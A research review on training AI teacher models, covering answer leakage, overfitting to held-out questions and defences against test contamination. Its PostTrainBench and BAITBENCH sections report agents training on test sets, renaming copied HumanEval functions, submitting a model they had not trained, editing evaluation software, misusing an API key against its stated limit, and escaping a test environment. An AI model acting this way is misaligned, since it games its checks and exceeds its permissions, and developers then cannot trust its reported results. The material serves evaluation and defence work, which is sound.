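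| Tutor's training | Gain on new problem | Solution handed over | Preferred to human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three measures | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No penalty for errors or handing over | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Student tested on the tutored problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The 13% is unreliable, because 27% of that tutor's messages reached the student blank, and a blank message can't leak anything.

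The gain hardly varies. The student did about as well on the new problem whether it had worked out the first solution or copied it. Giving away the answer therefore no longer earned the tutor extra reward, but it didn't reduce the reward either, so training didn't discourage it and the penalty was still necessary. Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

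When the student is a model, telling it the full solution isn't necessarily cheating, since that solution is a worked example for the next problem. Macina and colleagues object to it because they want tutors for people, who learn more from working problems out themselves.

During development, some tutors got around the hiding by telling the student the answer and having the student repeat it, so the answer stayed visible in what the student said. On a problem with different numbers, the student couldn't reuse a repeated number but could reuse a repeated method, so the judge also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates. The trained 27-billion-weight tutor also stopped assigning independent work altogether, presumably because the work would help only on later problems, which the reward doesn't cover.

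Another option is to hide the test questions from the teacher so that it can't give away the answers. *TeachBench* (2026), a test of teaching ability, gives teachers a list of knowledge points but not the questions their student will face. The best teacher raised the student's accuracy by 7.63 points. However, a teacher trained on these scores could still overfit to the test.

### Sakana's explanations

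The risk of leaking is greatest when the teacher's prompt contains the solution. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) built such a teacher at the company Sakana AI and described it in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. The teacher receives a question q and its solution s, and writes an explanation t that connects them. Students later train on these explanations. To save computation, they calculate the teacher's reward from the probabilities that an existing student model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word), rather than by training a student.

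The first term measures how likely the student finds the solution after reading the explanation:

r_SS = avg log P_student(s | q, t) + α · min log P_student(s | q, t)

The average and minimum are over the tokens of the solution. A teacher could maximise this term by copying the solution into the explanation, so a second term measures how surprising the explanation itself would be to a student that had seen only the question:

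r_KL = avg D_KL(P_teacher(t | q, s) ‖ P_student(t | q)) + α · max D_KL(P_teacher(t | q, s) ‖ P_student(t | q))

D_KL measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's at each token of the explanation, and it is zero where they agree. The full reward is

r = r_SS − λ · r_KL

with λ = 3 and α = 0.01.

If the teacher is certain to write the answer as its next token, D_KL is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gives that token. D_KL is 4.6 if the answer comes in the first line and the student gives it a 1% chance, but 0.1 if it comes at the end of a derivation that has raised that chance to 90%. The second term therefore discourages stating the solution before the reasoning that leads to it. The teacher can still give the answer at the end of an argument the student can follow, or give an answer the student already thought likely.

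To test the explanations, Cetin and colleagues trained students on them and then gave the students new problems without explanations. The average score of a student with seven billion weights rose from 39.2% to 49.5% across three benchmarks. When the researchers trained a teacher with only the first reward term, it learned to repeat the solution as its explanation. Students trained on that teacher's output averaged 34.1%, worse than before training, which showed that the first term alone had rewarded harmful explanations.

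This drop appeared on all three benchmarks. The teacher's lead over DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model whose explanations brought the same student to 46.6%, is less certain. One benchmark, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, and the teacher led by one question there. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, warn that two runs of the same model on such a small test can differ by up to 15 points.

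If the reward used only averages, the teacher could hide one unexplained leap among many easy steps. The min and max terms protect against this. When Cetin and colleagues removed them, the explanations grew to almost twice the length of DeepSeek-R1's and became full of repetition, and the students' average score fell to 47.4%.

### When the teacher knows the solution but writes nothing

A solution can also reach the student without any message. In on-policy self-distillation, two copies of one model act as teacher and student. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher also sees a reference solution, and at each point in the student's answer it gives a probability for every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student can still pick up information it won't have later, although this isn't reward gaming because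 the teacher gets no reward for the student's results.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, proved that the quantity this training minimises has two parts:

L = L* + I(next token; reference solution | question, text so far)

The first part, L*, is the student's distance from the teacher's average predictions over all the reference solutions the question might have had. The second part, mutual information, is how much the teacher's next token depends on which reference it saw. A student that can't see the reference has no legitimate way to reduce this part. Suppose half of all reference solutions to a type of geometry problem begin with algebra and half with a diagram. The teacher can predict the opening from the reference, but the student can do no better than give each a 50% chance, which leaves a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. However, each training question comes with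 one particular reference, so the student can close the gap on those questions by memorising which solution goes with which question.

Yang and colleagues argue that the student learns correlations between questions and their reference solutions instead of better reasoning. The student also learned to write as if it could see the reference solution, as the teacher can. One trained model wrote that "the reference solution" contradicted its own calculation, although it had not been given one. Such remarks became more common over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. Yang and colleagues instead use the correctness of the student's final answer to determine whether its tokens become more or less likely, and use the teacher only to determine by how much. This brought average accuracy on five benchmarks to 56.2%, compared with 52.5% for self-distillation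 and 53.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) mentions researchers who attribute the decline to well-informed teachers discouraging the student from expressing doubt. The reference may also matter less than it seems. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that a small student improved by 1.8 points when its teacher had no reference, 1.7 points when the teacher had the answer to a different problem, and 3.1 points when the teacher had a polished solution. The teacher was set to reason at length and the student to answer directly, so the student could learn from that difference alone. When the student also reasoned at length, its accuracy fell with the same references. The remarks about an invisible solution are still good evidence that some information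 leaks, but leakage may not explain the whole decline.

### Choosing between the defences

Removing the teacher's message before the test and changing the question work best together, as in SOAR. If only the message is removed, a student that trained on "the answer is 53" can score 95% on that question from memory and still have a 20% chance of getting the next one right. Changing only the question stops the student from copying the final answer, but the student may be following a method from the message that it will lose when the message is removed. The new questions must also be absent from the training data, or the student could have memorised them too.

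The drawback is that training students takes a lot of compute. Macina and colleagues needed only 10 to 12 hours on eight graphics processors to train each tutor, with further processors running the student and judge, because their student never trains. One compromise is to train the teacher with a reward that takes little compute, as Cetin and colleagues at Sakana did, and periodically train students on samples of the teacher's output to check that the reward still predicts what they learn. Cetin and colleagues found a strong correlation (above 0.89) between reward and students' later results, but they measured it before reinforcement learning, when the teacher had not yet had a chance to exploit the reward.

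A penalty is the only one of these defences that directly discourages the teacher from giving the answer away, so it is still worth having in a tutor for people. For a teacher that only produces training data, it is a weaker safeguard than testing the student on new questions, because it depends on a judge recognising the leak and would miss an answer hidden in a code.

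## Choosing the questions that score the student

A developer who tests students on new questions, without the teacher's message in view, still has to choose those questions. SOAR's teacher never sees its reward questions, so it can't copy their answers into a lesson. But every reward depends on those questions and reveals a little about them. Over enough rounds, a teacher could learn to raise scores on those 359 competition problems without learning how to make a student better at mathematics.

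### Fitting questions the teacher never sees

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that participants in a machine learning competition can raise their score on a public leaderboard using only the scores of their earlier submissions. The paper's attack submits random yes-or-no answers, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. These submissions are right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up the small advantages. With 1,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answers would score about 71%, although the attacker knows nothing about the subject and would average 50% on any other questions.

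Training a teacher resembles this attack, because each update makes high-scoring material more likely and the small advantages build up in the teacher's weights. The teacher has much less control than the attacker, who sets the answer to each question separately. It can only change a student's answers by training the student, and one lesson affects many answers at once. Overfitting should therefore be slower, but hiding the questions doesn't prevent it.

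The simplest cause is lucky selection, where a dataset wins a round because its students happened to get a few extra answers right. The update then reinforces whatever the dataset contained. This luck tends to cancel out if the next round uses different questions, but if the questions are the same, some of the luck recurs and the teacher can build on it.

A teacher can also teach too narrowly. Suppose 10% of the reward questions involve converting between number bases, compared with 2% of the problems the student will meet later. A lesson that raises accuracy on this topic by 50 points raises the reward by 5 points, but raises accuracy on the later problems by only 1 point. The student has learned a real skill, so an auditor who reads the lesson will find nothing wrong with it.

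Meta-gradients let the teacher fit the scoring questions faster because they carry more information than a single score. A score on 64 questions can take only 65 values, so it gives the teacher at most about 6 bits. Meta-gradients provide a separate reward for every training example, so the teacher can favour examples that help with those exact questions, even if they help with nothing else.

### Noise in 64 questions and in 1,000

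SOAR's promotion threshold is a gain of 1 point, averaged over 16 students in each of three rounds. Each student answers 64 questions, so the 48 students together need at least 31 more correct answers than their baselines. If SOAR tested only one student once, a single lucky answer would be enough for promotion, because it would raise the student's score by 1.56 points.

Averaging over students removes only part of the noise. Let σ_t be the standard deviation caused by accidents in individual training runs, and σ_q the standard deviation caused by which questions the software draws. With R rounds and m students per round,

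variance of the average reward = σ_q² / R + σ_t² / (R × m)

The first term doesn't depend on m, because all the students in a round answer the same questions and are compared with the same baseline score. If σ_q and σ_t are both 1.5 points, the average that decides promotion has a standard error of 0.89 points, and training 1,000 students per round would only reduce it to 0.87. Using 256 questions instead of 64 would halve σ_q and reduce the standard error to about 0.48.

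With a standard error of 0.89, a useless teacher would pass the threshold in about 13% of checks. No SOAR run had more than four promotions in 200 rounds, so the real noise was probably smaller.

SOAR draws a new sample of questions each round, so the effect of any one sample averages out over time. But every sample comes from the same fixed pool, and even HARP's has only 714 problems. After many rounds, the average reward therefore approaches the student's gain on that pool, which may reflect the pool's quirks.

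A larger test still leaves room for luck. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 questions and the student answers half of them correctly. The standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points.

The developer now trains students on 100 datasets, none of which improves the students, and keeps the dataset with the best score. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. A useless dataset will therefore appear about 4 points better than it is, but this advantage will disappear on new questions.

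The students' errors are probably correlated, because students that start from the same weights get many of the same questions right. If the correlation is ρ, the false gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, it would halve to 2 points.

Choosing the best of many candidates also inflates the score less than combining the information from their scores. The best of Blum and Hardt's 1,000 random submissions would score about 55%, compared with 71% for the majority vote. A developer who picks one dataset from a large batch therefore runs less risk than one who trains a teacher on the same scores round after round.

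### Revealing less of each score

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues designed a way to reuse the same held-back data many times in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). To show how reuse can inflate scores, they generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-back ones, with random labels and 10,000 attributes unrelated to the labels. An analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined them. The result scored over 63% on the held-back examples, although no method could be expected to do better than 50% on new ones.

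Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst can learn about the held-back data. To apply it to a teacher, the developer would divide the questions into an open set and a held-back set, and software would score each student on both. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the software returns the open score, so the teacher learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-back score with some random noise added, and uses up one of a fixed number of corrections. It also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering when no corrections are left. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the random-label experiment.

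Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the student's true accuracy until the budget runs out. The number of queries allowed grows exponentially with the number of held-back questions, n, as long as the number of queries that overfit grows more slowly than n². In principle, that is enough for a teacher trained for thousands of rounds.

The guarantee requires too many questions to be practical. The formula requires nearly seven million held-back questions to ensure with 95% probability that 1,000 student scores are all accurate to within 5 points, even with a budget of one correction. Dwork and colleagues say that the constants in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with much looser settings. With a few thousand questions, Thresholdout is a sensible precaution, but it provides no useful guarantee. A teacher that kept overfitting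 the open set would also use up the budget of corrections and halt training.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder reveals even less, because it reports a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin and otherwise repeats the old score. This stops participants from learning from small fluctuations. When Blum and Hardt used their attack on 4,000 labels, an ordinary leaderboard soon became badly misleading, while the Ladder's scores stayed nearly accurate.

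The Ladder's guarantee covers the best score so far, but not the score of every submission. For k submissions and n questions, the error is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With 1,000 questions and 10,000 submissions, the error bound is 25 points, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Lowering it to 5 points would take about 170,000 questions. The guarantee therefore allows thousands of rounds but is too loose to be much use for a question set of ordinary size.

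The Ladder is also a poor source of rewards for a teacher like SOAR's, which learns by comparing four datasets. In most rounds, none of the four would beat the record by the required margin, so all would get the same reward and the teacher would learn nothing. The Ladder is better for occasional decisions, such as whether to promote a student or which saved version of the teacher to keep. SOAR already requires a margin for promotion, but its teacher still learns from every reward.

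Running several teachers makes the problem worse. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when one participant holds several accounts, the number of questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer who trains ten teachers on the same questions is much like a participant with ten accounts.

### Whether the record of reused benchmarks is reassuring

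Researchers have reused some test sets for years with less harm than these calculations suggest. In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested existing image-recognition models on new images. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), the models' ranking was very close to their ranking on ImageNet, the photo collection the field had long used. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in 120 competitions on the platform Kaggle, where the final ranking came from a separate test set used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

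A trained teacher might do worse for several reasons. One is the size of the tests. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that test sets in machine learning typically have at least ten thousand examples. SOAR's pool of reward questions is far smaller. Another reason is that a teacher's update uses every difference in score, however small. A person may only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one, which Blum and Hardt point out is in effect following the Ladder's rule.

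People also make fewer attempts than a teacher model does. In the Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt analysed, 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, or about nine each. A 200-round SOAR run tests 3,200 students and uses all the results to train one teacher. The top entries in the contest were highly correlated, which would have reduced the advantage of picking the luckiest entry. The same may be true of SOAR's students, since they start each round from the same weights.

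Automated tuning is a closer comparison. Developers often have software try many training settings and keep whichever scores best on validation data. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed records of such searches from seven earlier studies. They measured

overtuning = test error of the current choice − lowest test error of any choice so far

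A score can be inflated without any overtuning. If every setting looks 3 points better than it is, the software still picks the right one and overtuning is zero. A teacher is overtuned in the same sense if an earlier version would have taught better than the one with the highest reward.

Schneider and colleagues set aside the 38.5% of searches that barely improved test results at any point. They found no overtuning in about 60% of the rest, but in about 10% the final choice was worse than the first setting tried. Searches from one study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half.

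These searches tried settings at random or from a fixed grid, so all the damage came from lucky selection. A teacher also adapts to its scores, as Bayesian optimisation does when it uses past scores to decide what to try next. Schneider and colleagues cite a study in which Bayesian optimisation inflated validation scores more than random search did, and the inflation grew with the number of attempts, yet the settings it finally chose were slightly better on test data. Another study they cite found no significant link between inflation and the number of attempts.

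The benchmark record suggests that some question sets remain useful even after heavy reuse. But this evidence mostly concerns large tests and human researchers, and results from automated tuning are mixed, so a developer should measure overfitting for each teacher.

### How recent systems divide their questions

Sundaram and colleagues held back a randomly chosen half of the hard problems for the final test and did not use them to tune SOAR's settings or pick the best promoted student. Students could either practise on the teacher's questions first or mix them with real problems throughout. To avoid favouring SOAR, the researchers chose between these options based on how the comparison methods performed.

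A random split can reveal overfitting to particular questions, but not to patterns that run through the whole source, because both halves share them. OlympiadBench is a stricter test because it supplied no reward questions. Sundaram and colleagues report in their text that the promoted questions improved OlympiadBench results over direct training by 6 points when the teacher had trained on MATH and by 3 points when it had trained on HARP. Their full results table instead gives 3.7 points for MATH and 5.1 for HARP, making the HARP gain the larger one.

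Either way, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The test has only 158 problems, so a gain of 3.7 points is about six problems, and results varied between runs, with standard deviations of about 3 points.

The trained teachers' advantage over an untrained teacher was less clear on OlympiadBench than on MATH and HARP, although the teachers trained on HARP reached the highest peak. Much of the transfer may therefore have come from giving the student easier questions of any kind to practise on. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that training mainly improved teaching within the teacher's own domain.

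Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) had far more data to draw on in *DataRater*. They trained a small model to rate texts, so that other models could train on the highest-rated ones. This teacher learns from meta-gradients, which makes overfitting to the scoring texts a particular concern. But at each step, the software measures each student's error on a new batch of 128 texts from a part of the data that the students don't train on. The researchers used the teacher from step 8,000, by which point the software had drawn about a million of these texts per student.

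The final evaluation was less strict. Calian and colleagues chose which version of the teacher to use by comparing four stages of its training on four benchmarks and some Wikipedia text, then reported results on the same tests. Those tests were therefore not a sealed test set, which is a set of questions that never influence the teacher's training or any choice between teachers. But the researchers also reported results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions that they hadn't used to choose the teacher. Filtering the data improved ARC Easy results in 11 of 12 cases, so choosing among a few versions can't explain much of the overall gain.

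Thrush and colleagues, who used meta-gradients to put pictures into a model's weights, tested their teachers on Wikipedia articles that hadn't appeared in training. This checked that the teachers could handle new text, but not whether they had overfit to the target, because the researchers used the same target for the reward and for measuring success.

None of these three papers plots a teacher's reward against its students' performance on a sealed test over the course of training. Sundaram and colleagues plot only the reward, while Calian and colleagues plot benchmark results at four stages but not the reward. Schneider and colleagues come closest, plotting validation and test results during automated tuning. In some searches both improve together, but in others the validation score keeps improving after the test result starts to worsen. Without a similar plot for a trained teacher, nobody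 can say how many rounds a given pool of reward questions will last.

### A procedure for dividing the questions

A developer can produce that plot while training a teacher, by dividing the questions as follows.

1. **Make three pools before training starts.** One supplies the reward questions, the second is for monitoring, and the third is the sealed test set. With 6,000 questions, a reasonable split would be 3,000, 1,000 and 2,000. When questions are scarce, a monitoring pool has a real cost: in one tuning study that Schneider and colleagues cite, holding back an extra set for choosing between settings made the final results worse.

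2. **Make the sealed set large enough to detect the gain that matters.** Test both students on the same questions. If they differ in whether they are right on a share d of n questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about √(d/n). With d = 0.2 and n = 2,000, that is 1 point, so a gain of 2 points would be just detectable.

3. **Draw new reward questions every round, from as large a pool as possible.** Drawing 256 questions from a pool of 3,000 for 200 rounds uses each one about 17 times, roughly half as often as in SOAR's MATH runs. If software can generate new problems with reliable answers, no question needs to appear twice. Once the luck of the draw accounts for most of the noise, spend extra computation on more questions before training more students.

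4. **Check the monitoring pool every 20 rounds or so.** Train students on a sample of the teacher's current material, test them on the monitoring questions, and plot the result beside their gain on the reward questions. Replace the saved teacher only when a new one beats it by a margin set in advance, as in the Ladder. If the reward gain keeps rising over several checks while the monitoring gain stays flat or falls, stop training and go back to the saved teacher.

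5. **Open the sealed set once, after making every other choice.** *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Include some questions from a different source, since a random split can't reveal teaching that is too narrow for the wider subject. Test only the chosen teacher, because testing five and reporting the best would bring lucky selection back. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, suggests preparing several test sets and turning each into a validation set after use, so the opened questions can serve as the next teacher's monitoring pool.

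## Keeping test material out of the teacher's reach

Dividing the questions into pools helps only if the teacher can't open the sealed pools. SOAR's teacher can't open files, but developers also use AI agents as teachers, and these are language models that can run commands, browse the web and start training runs. An agent told to raise a student's score on a public benchmark can often download the benchmark with its answers.

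### The rules of PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* is a detailed study of agents in this position. It gave agents ten hours on one H100 graphics processor to train one of four small base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, for one of seven benchmarks. (A base model has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions.) The benchmarks covered competition mathematics, school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), creative writing, health advice and function calling (BFCL), which means writing correctly formatted commands for other software. The leading agents attempted all 28 combinations three times, for 84 runs each.

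The agent could see much of the test. It could run a script that scored the student on the same benchmark used for the final score, and it had unrestricted internet access. The rules prohibited training on test questions or answers, changing the scoring script, and training or submitting any model except the one assigned.

After each run, a second agent, based on GPT-5.1 Codex, read the first agent's code and judged whether it had trained on test data or used a forbidden model. If it found either violation, the run received the untrained base model's score. Under the judge's instructions, agents could look at the questions and use similar datasets that didn't overlap with the test. The judge had to count unclear overlap as a violation, but also to clear a run if the evidence against contamination was stronger than the evidence for it, so it could reasonably decide either way when overlap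 was possible but unlikely.

Reverting to the base score is a mild penalty. On HumanEval, the base models averaged 12.8%, and the best agent in the study averaged about 40%. Suppose cheating would bring 90%, and the judge catches a share d of cheats. Cheating then earns more on average whenever

(1 − d) × 90 + d × 12.8 > 40

so the judge has to catch about 65% of cheats before honest work earns more. The agents' prompt mentioned neither the judge nor the penalty, and nobody was training the agents on the result, so the penalty mainly kept inflated scores off the leaderboard. For an agent trained on its score, the size of the penalty would matter a great deal.

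### What the agents did

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions that companies had trained for general use. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. Some of the improvement probably came from teaching the students to answer in the right format, because the base models reached 18.1% without further training when the prompt included a few solved examples.

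In early trials with a simpler prompt, one agent edited the evaluation software to inflate its score, and another downloaded a finished model. In response, the researchers added more rules and the judge. When they later tested more agents, the judge still found 23 cases of contamination across five agents. Twelve were in Opus 4.6's 84 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

The judge flagged Opus 4.6 twelve times. Eight of those flags were on HumanEval, where it had only twelve runs, three with each of four base models. The judge never flagged its runs with SmolLM3-3B. If each flag represents one run, Opus 4.6 used test material in eight of its nine HumanEval runs with the other three models, but in only four of its 72 runs on other benchmarks. The overall rate of 14% is therefore a poor guide to how likely it was to cheat on a given task.

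The simplest way to cheat was to train on the test set. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Other agents pasted test questions into their own scripts and called them synthetic examples. In one such script, Opus 4.6 added "_custom" to the names of HumanEval functions but kept their logic and test cases.

Some agents wrote new training data based on what they had seen of the evaluation. Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its student had failed, by number, and wrote examples to fix them. Kimi K2.5 took the topics and marking criteria from the health benchmark's files and wrote examples to match. Contamination could also come through someone else's dataset. Opus 4.6 trained on a public collection of coding exercises that included problems derived from HumanEval, which an agent could do without knowing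 where the problems came from.

Kimi K2.5 also submitted a model it hadn't trained. After its attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced garbage, it submitted the finished version that Qwen's developers had released and explained the swap in a script comment. New test questions wouldn't expose this kind of cheating, because the substitute really is better than the base model.

Long runs may also weaken rules that appear only in text. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had an OpenAI API key that it was allowed to use only for scoring. About two and a half hours into one run, it wrote that it wasn't allowed to use the key to generate training data. At about seven hours, after several failed training attempts, it used the key for that anyway. The researchers suspect that the restriction was no longer in the text the agent could see.

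### A test set labelled "train"

BFCL is the clearest case where error and gaming are hard to separate. A copy of the dataset on the download site Hugging Face has a subset named "train" that contains the evaluation questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on these questions. A person in a hurry could easily make the same mistake, since "train" normally marks data that are safe to train on. The researchers call this reward hacking, but they also say the agent failed to recognise what the subset contained.

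The score is inflated either way, so discarding it is right. The reason for loading the file matters more for prevention, because renaming the subset would fix an honest mistake, but an agent looking for the answers would probably find another copy. But if the teacher is trained on its students' scores, the reason hardly matters, because the update would reinforce loading the file either way.

This also casts some doubt on the paper's most impressive result, which came from the same agent on the same benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's finished version scored 67%. The judge presumably cleared that run, since a flagged run would have received the base score. But the result needs checking on new function-calling questions before anyone concludes that the agent outperformed Google's engineers.

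### When targeting a weakness becomes cheating

Teachers are supposed to respond to a student's mistakes, as GPT-4o did in *DataEnvGym*. But *PostTrainBench* counts data based on observed test failures as contamination, even though its rules let agents run the evaluation and look at the questions.

Suppose a student fails question 69, which requires a command containing a list inside another list. The teacher could teach the skill by writing 200 varied exercises on nested lists, or teach the answer by writing one exercise with the same function and values as question 69. It could also write something in between, such as 20 exercises that use the same function with different values. No judge can precisely separate teaching the skill from teaching the answer in such cases.

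The developer can more easily control where the mistakes come from. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) separates leaked test questions from leaked source material by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. For question 69 it would have, with either approach, so even the good exercises make the final score a poor estimate of performance on unseen questions. If the developer instead shows the teacher mistakes from a separate development set, the teacher can study them in any detail, because copying those questions won't raise the final score unless the skill carries over to the test.

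### How far the findings extend

*PostTrainBench* tested agents that followed instructions, so it can't show how often a teacher would cheat after training on the reward. Its judge can also miss cheating or flag honest work. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro changed its student's configuration so that the scoring script would format the questions differently. It disclosed this in its final message, but the judge's instructions covered only data and models, not configuration changes.

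The results give little support to the researchers' suggestion that more capable agents break the rules more often. The researchers point to Opus 4.6, which had both the highest score and the most flags, but it also had three times as many runs as Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, and so more chances to be caught. Those two models scored only about 10% and both cheated, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags.

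In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) repeated a few *PostTrainBench* runs without four of its rules, including the ban on training on test data. The agent cheated in four of five runs. In one, the student reached 99.4% on HumanEval after two hours, compared with 53.0% in a ten-hour run under the original rules. In another small trial, the agent cheated in two of three runs, but in none of the three runs where it was told to log its experiments.

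Logging didn't prevent cheating in the researchers' main experiment, where every agent was told to log. Seven agents had to predict numbers or categories from tables of data, and the researchers had planted a shortcut that worked on the public test but not on a hidden one. In one task, the same devices or users appeared in both the training data and the public test, so the agent could look up part of the answer. The judges found cheating in 57.1% of runs. A warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

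On the classification task, accuracy fell by a median of 25 points from the public to the hidden test in runs judged to have cheated, and by half a point in the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so their verdicts were not fully independent of these drops. The tasks were also much simpler than training a language model.

*Maco-RL* (2026) reports evidence from a model that was being trained on its reward, although the tasks were in coding. In an early run on one set of tasks, the model used exposed reference solutions in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of rewarded attempts, so training was reinforcing copying. The researchers had to find and remove the solutions from version histories, build folders, package archives and caches.

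### Students that have already seen the test

A student model can be contaminated with benchmark questions even if the developer keeps the benchmark from the teacher. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four public base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out the next questions in the test set, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases.

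Three of the 20 benchmarks they tested were also in *PostTrainBench*. The table gives the share of each that the models reproduced.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |

Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This overcorrects, since a model might have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, fell from 100% to 3.7% because only 3.7% of the questions hadn't leaked. A model may also have seen a question without reproducing it in this test, so a zero in the table doesn't prove that the data is clean.

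Even if the student's earlier score is subtracted, a teacher can still be rewarded for answers the student had already memorised. Suppose a base model has memorised 80 of 100 answers but scores only 20%, because it usually writes them in a form the marking software rejects. A teacher that fixes the format can gain 60 points without teaching any mathematics. According to a summary of *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026), later training can revive test material that a base model absorbed earlier. Nobody in these studies checked the four *PostTrainBench* base models for this kind of leak. Checking a base model before choosing it as the student would take few resources compared with training a teacher.

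### Comparing the defences

The most direct defence is to isolate the agent from the answers. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, built a test environment that deletes a project's version history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. The agent can reach only the sites it needs to install software. This restriction matters because agents sometimes look up solutions online. When NIST, the US standards institute, reviewed agents' logs on 40 cybersecurity tasks, it found three instances in which GPT-5 had done this and one in which o3 had.

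Isolation is harder when the agent needs the internet to find training data, as in *PostTrainBench*. The developer could instead provide a fixed collection of documents already checked for test questions. A capable agent may also escape its isolation. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models escaped from a cybersecurity test into other organisations' systems. The operators had deliberately relaxed the safety settings, so the case is weak evidence of how often this happens.

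When a teacher only needs to produce data, the developer can use a stricter setup in which the teacher hands over a dataset and a separate machine trains the student from known weights and scores it. SOAR's software already works this way. The teacher then can't substitute another model or edit the scoring script, so the developer only has to check the data. *PostTrainBench* could not have used this setup without losing much of what it measured, because its agents chose their own training methods.

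A hidden test removes the reward for copying public questions. Angulo and colleagues point out that a model may still have seen the source documents for the questions, or learned the outcome of an event it is supposed to predict. Hidden tests also leak. Qin and colleagues had Kimi K3.1 Pro solve 63 command-line tasks with hidden grading rules. An automatic judge found that the model stated such rules in nine tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, although the instructions did not contain them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even benchmarks with restricted access can enter training through derived datasets or another model's outputs.

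Searching the training data for test questions catches careless copying. In *PostTrainBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a filter that removed any text defining a function with one of about 70 names from HumanEval. It would have missed functions with the "_custom" suffix that Opus 4.6 added. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used a more thorough search that compared each sample with questions from 30 benchmarks and had a language model check likely matches. This removed 20,671 samples, which made up only about 0.09% of the data but matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions.

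New questions are a better check, because their answers can't already be in the data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a faithful rewrite of GSM8K on which some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%. Qin and colleagues saw a larger drop for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from 83.8% on 89 coding tasks to 68.0% on modified versions. Some of that drop could be because the modified tasks were harder, so a developer should also test a model with no known exposure to the originals. The questions stay new only while the agent can't find them, and writing good replacements is expensive.

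A developer who controls the student's training can also try to correct a contaminated score. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose deliberately adding some test questions to the training data a known number of times, to learn how the model responds to questions it has memorised. Ten examples were enough to calibrate simple detectors. But when a question had appeared only once, the detectors ranked it above an unseen question 52–56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 64 or more copies, the detectors were nearly perfect. The method would therefore work better against an agent that repeats the test set many times than against one that adds each question once.

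Reviewing the agent's logs can show how it obtained a score, including whether it trained the submitted model at all, but it is slow. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collected 169 logs of agents doing machine learning research, with a median of 264 commands and over a million characters. The median log had one command that involved cheating. In *BenchShield* (2026), which found cheating in 314 of 456 runs, agents typically did legitimate work first, so checks at the start and end would have missed the cheating.

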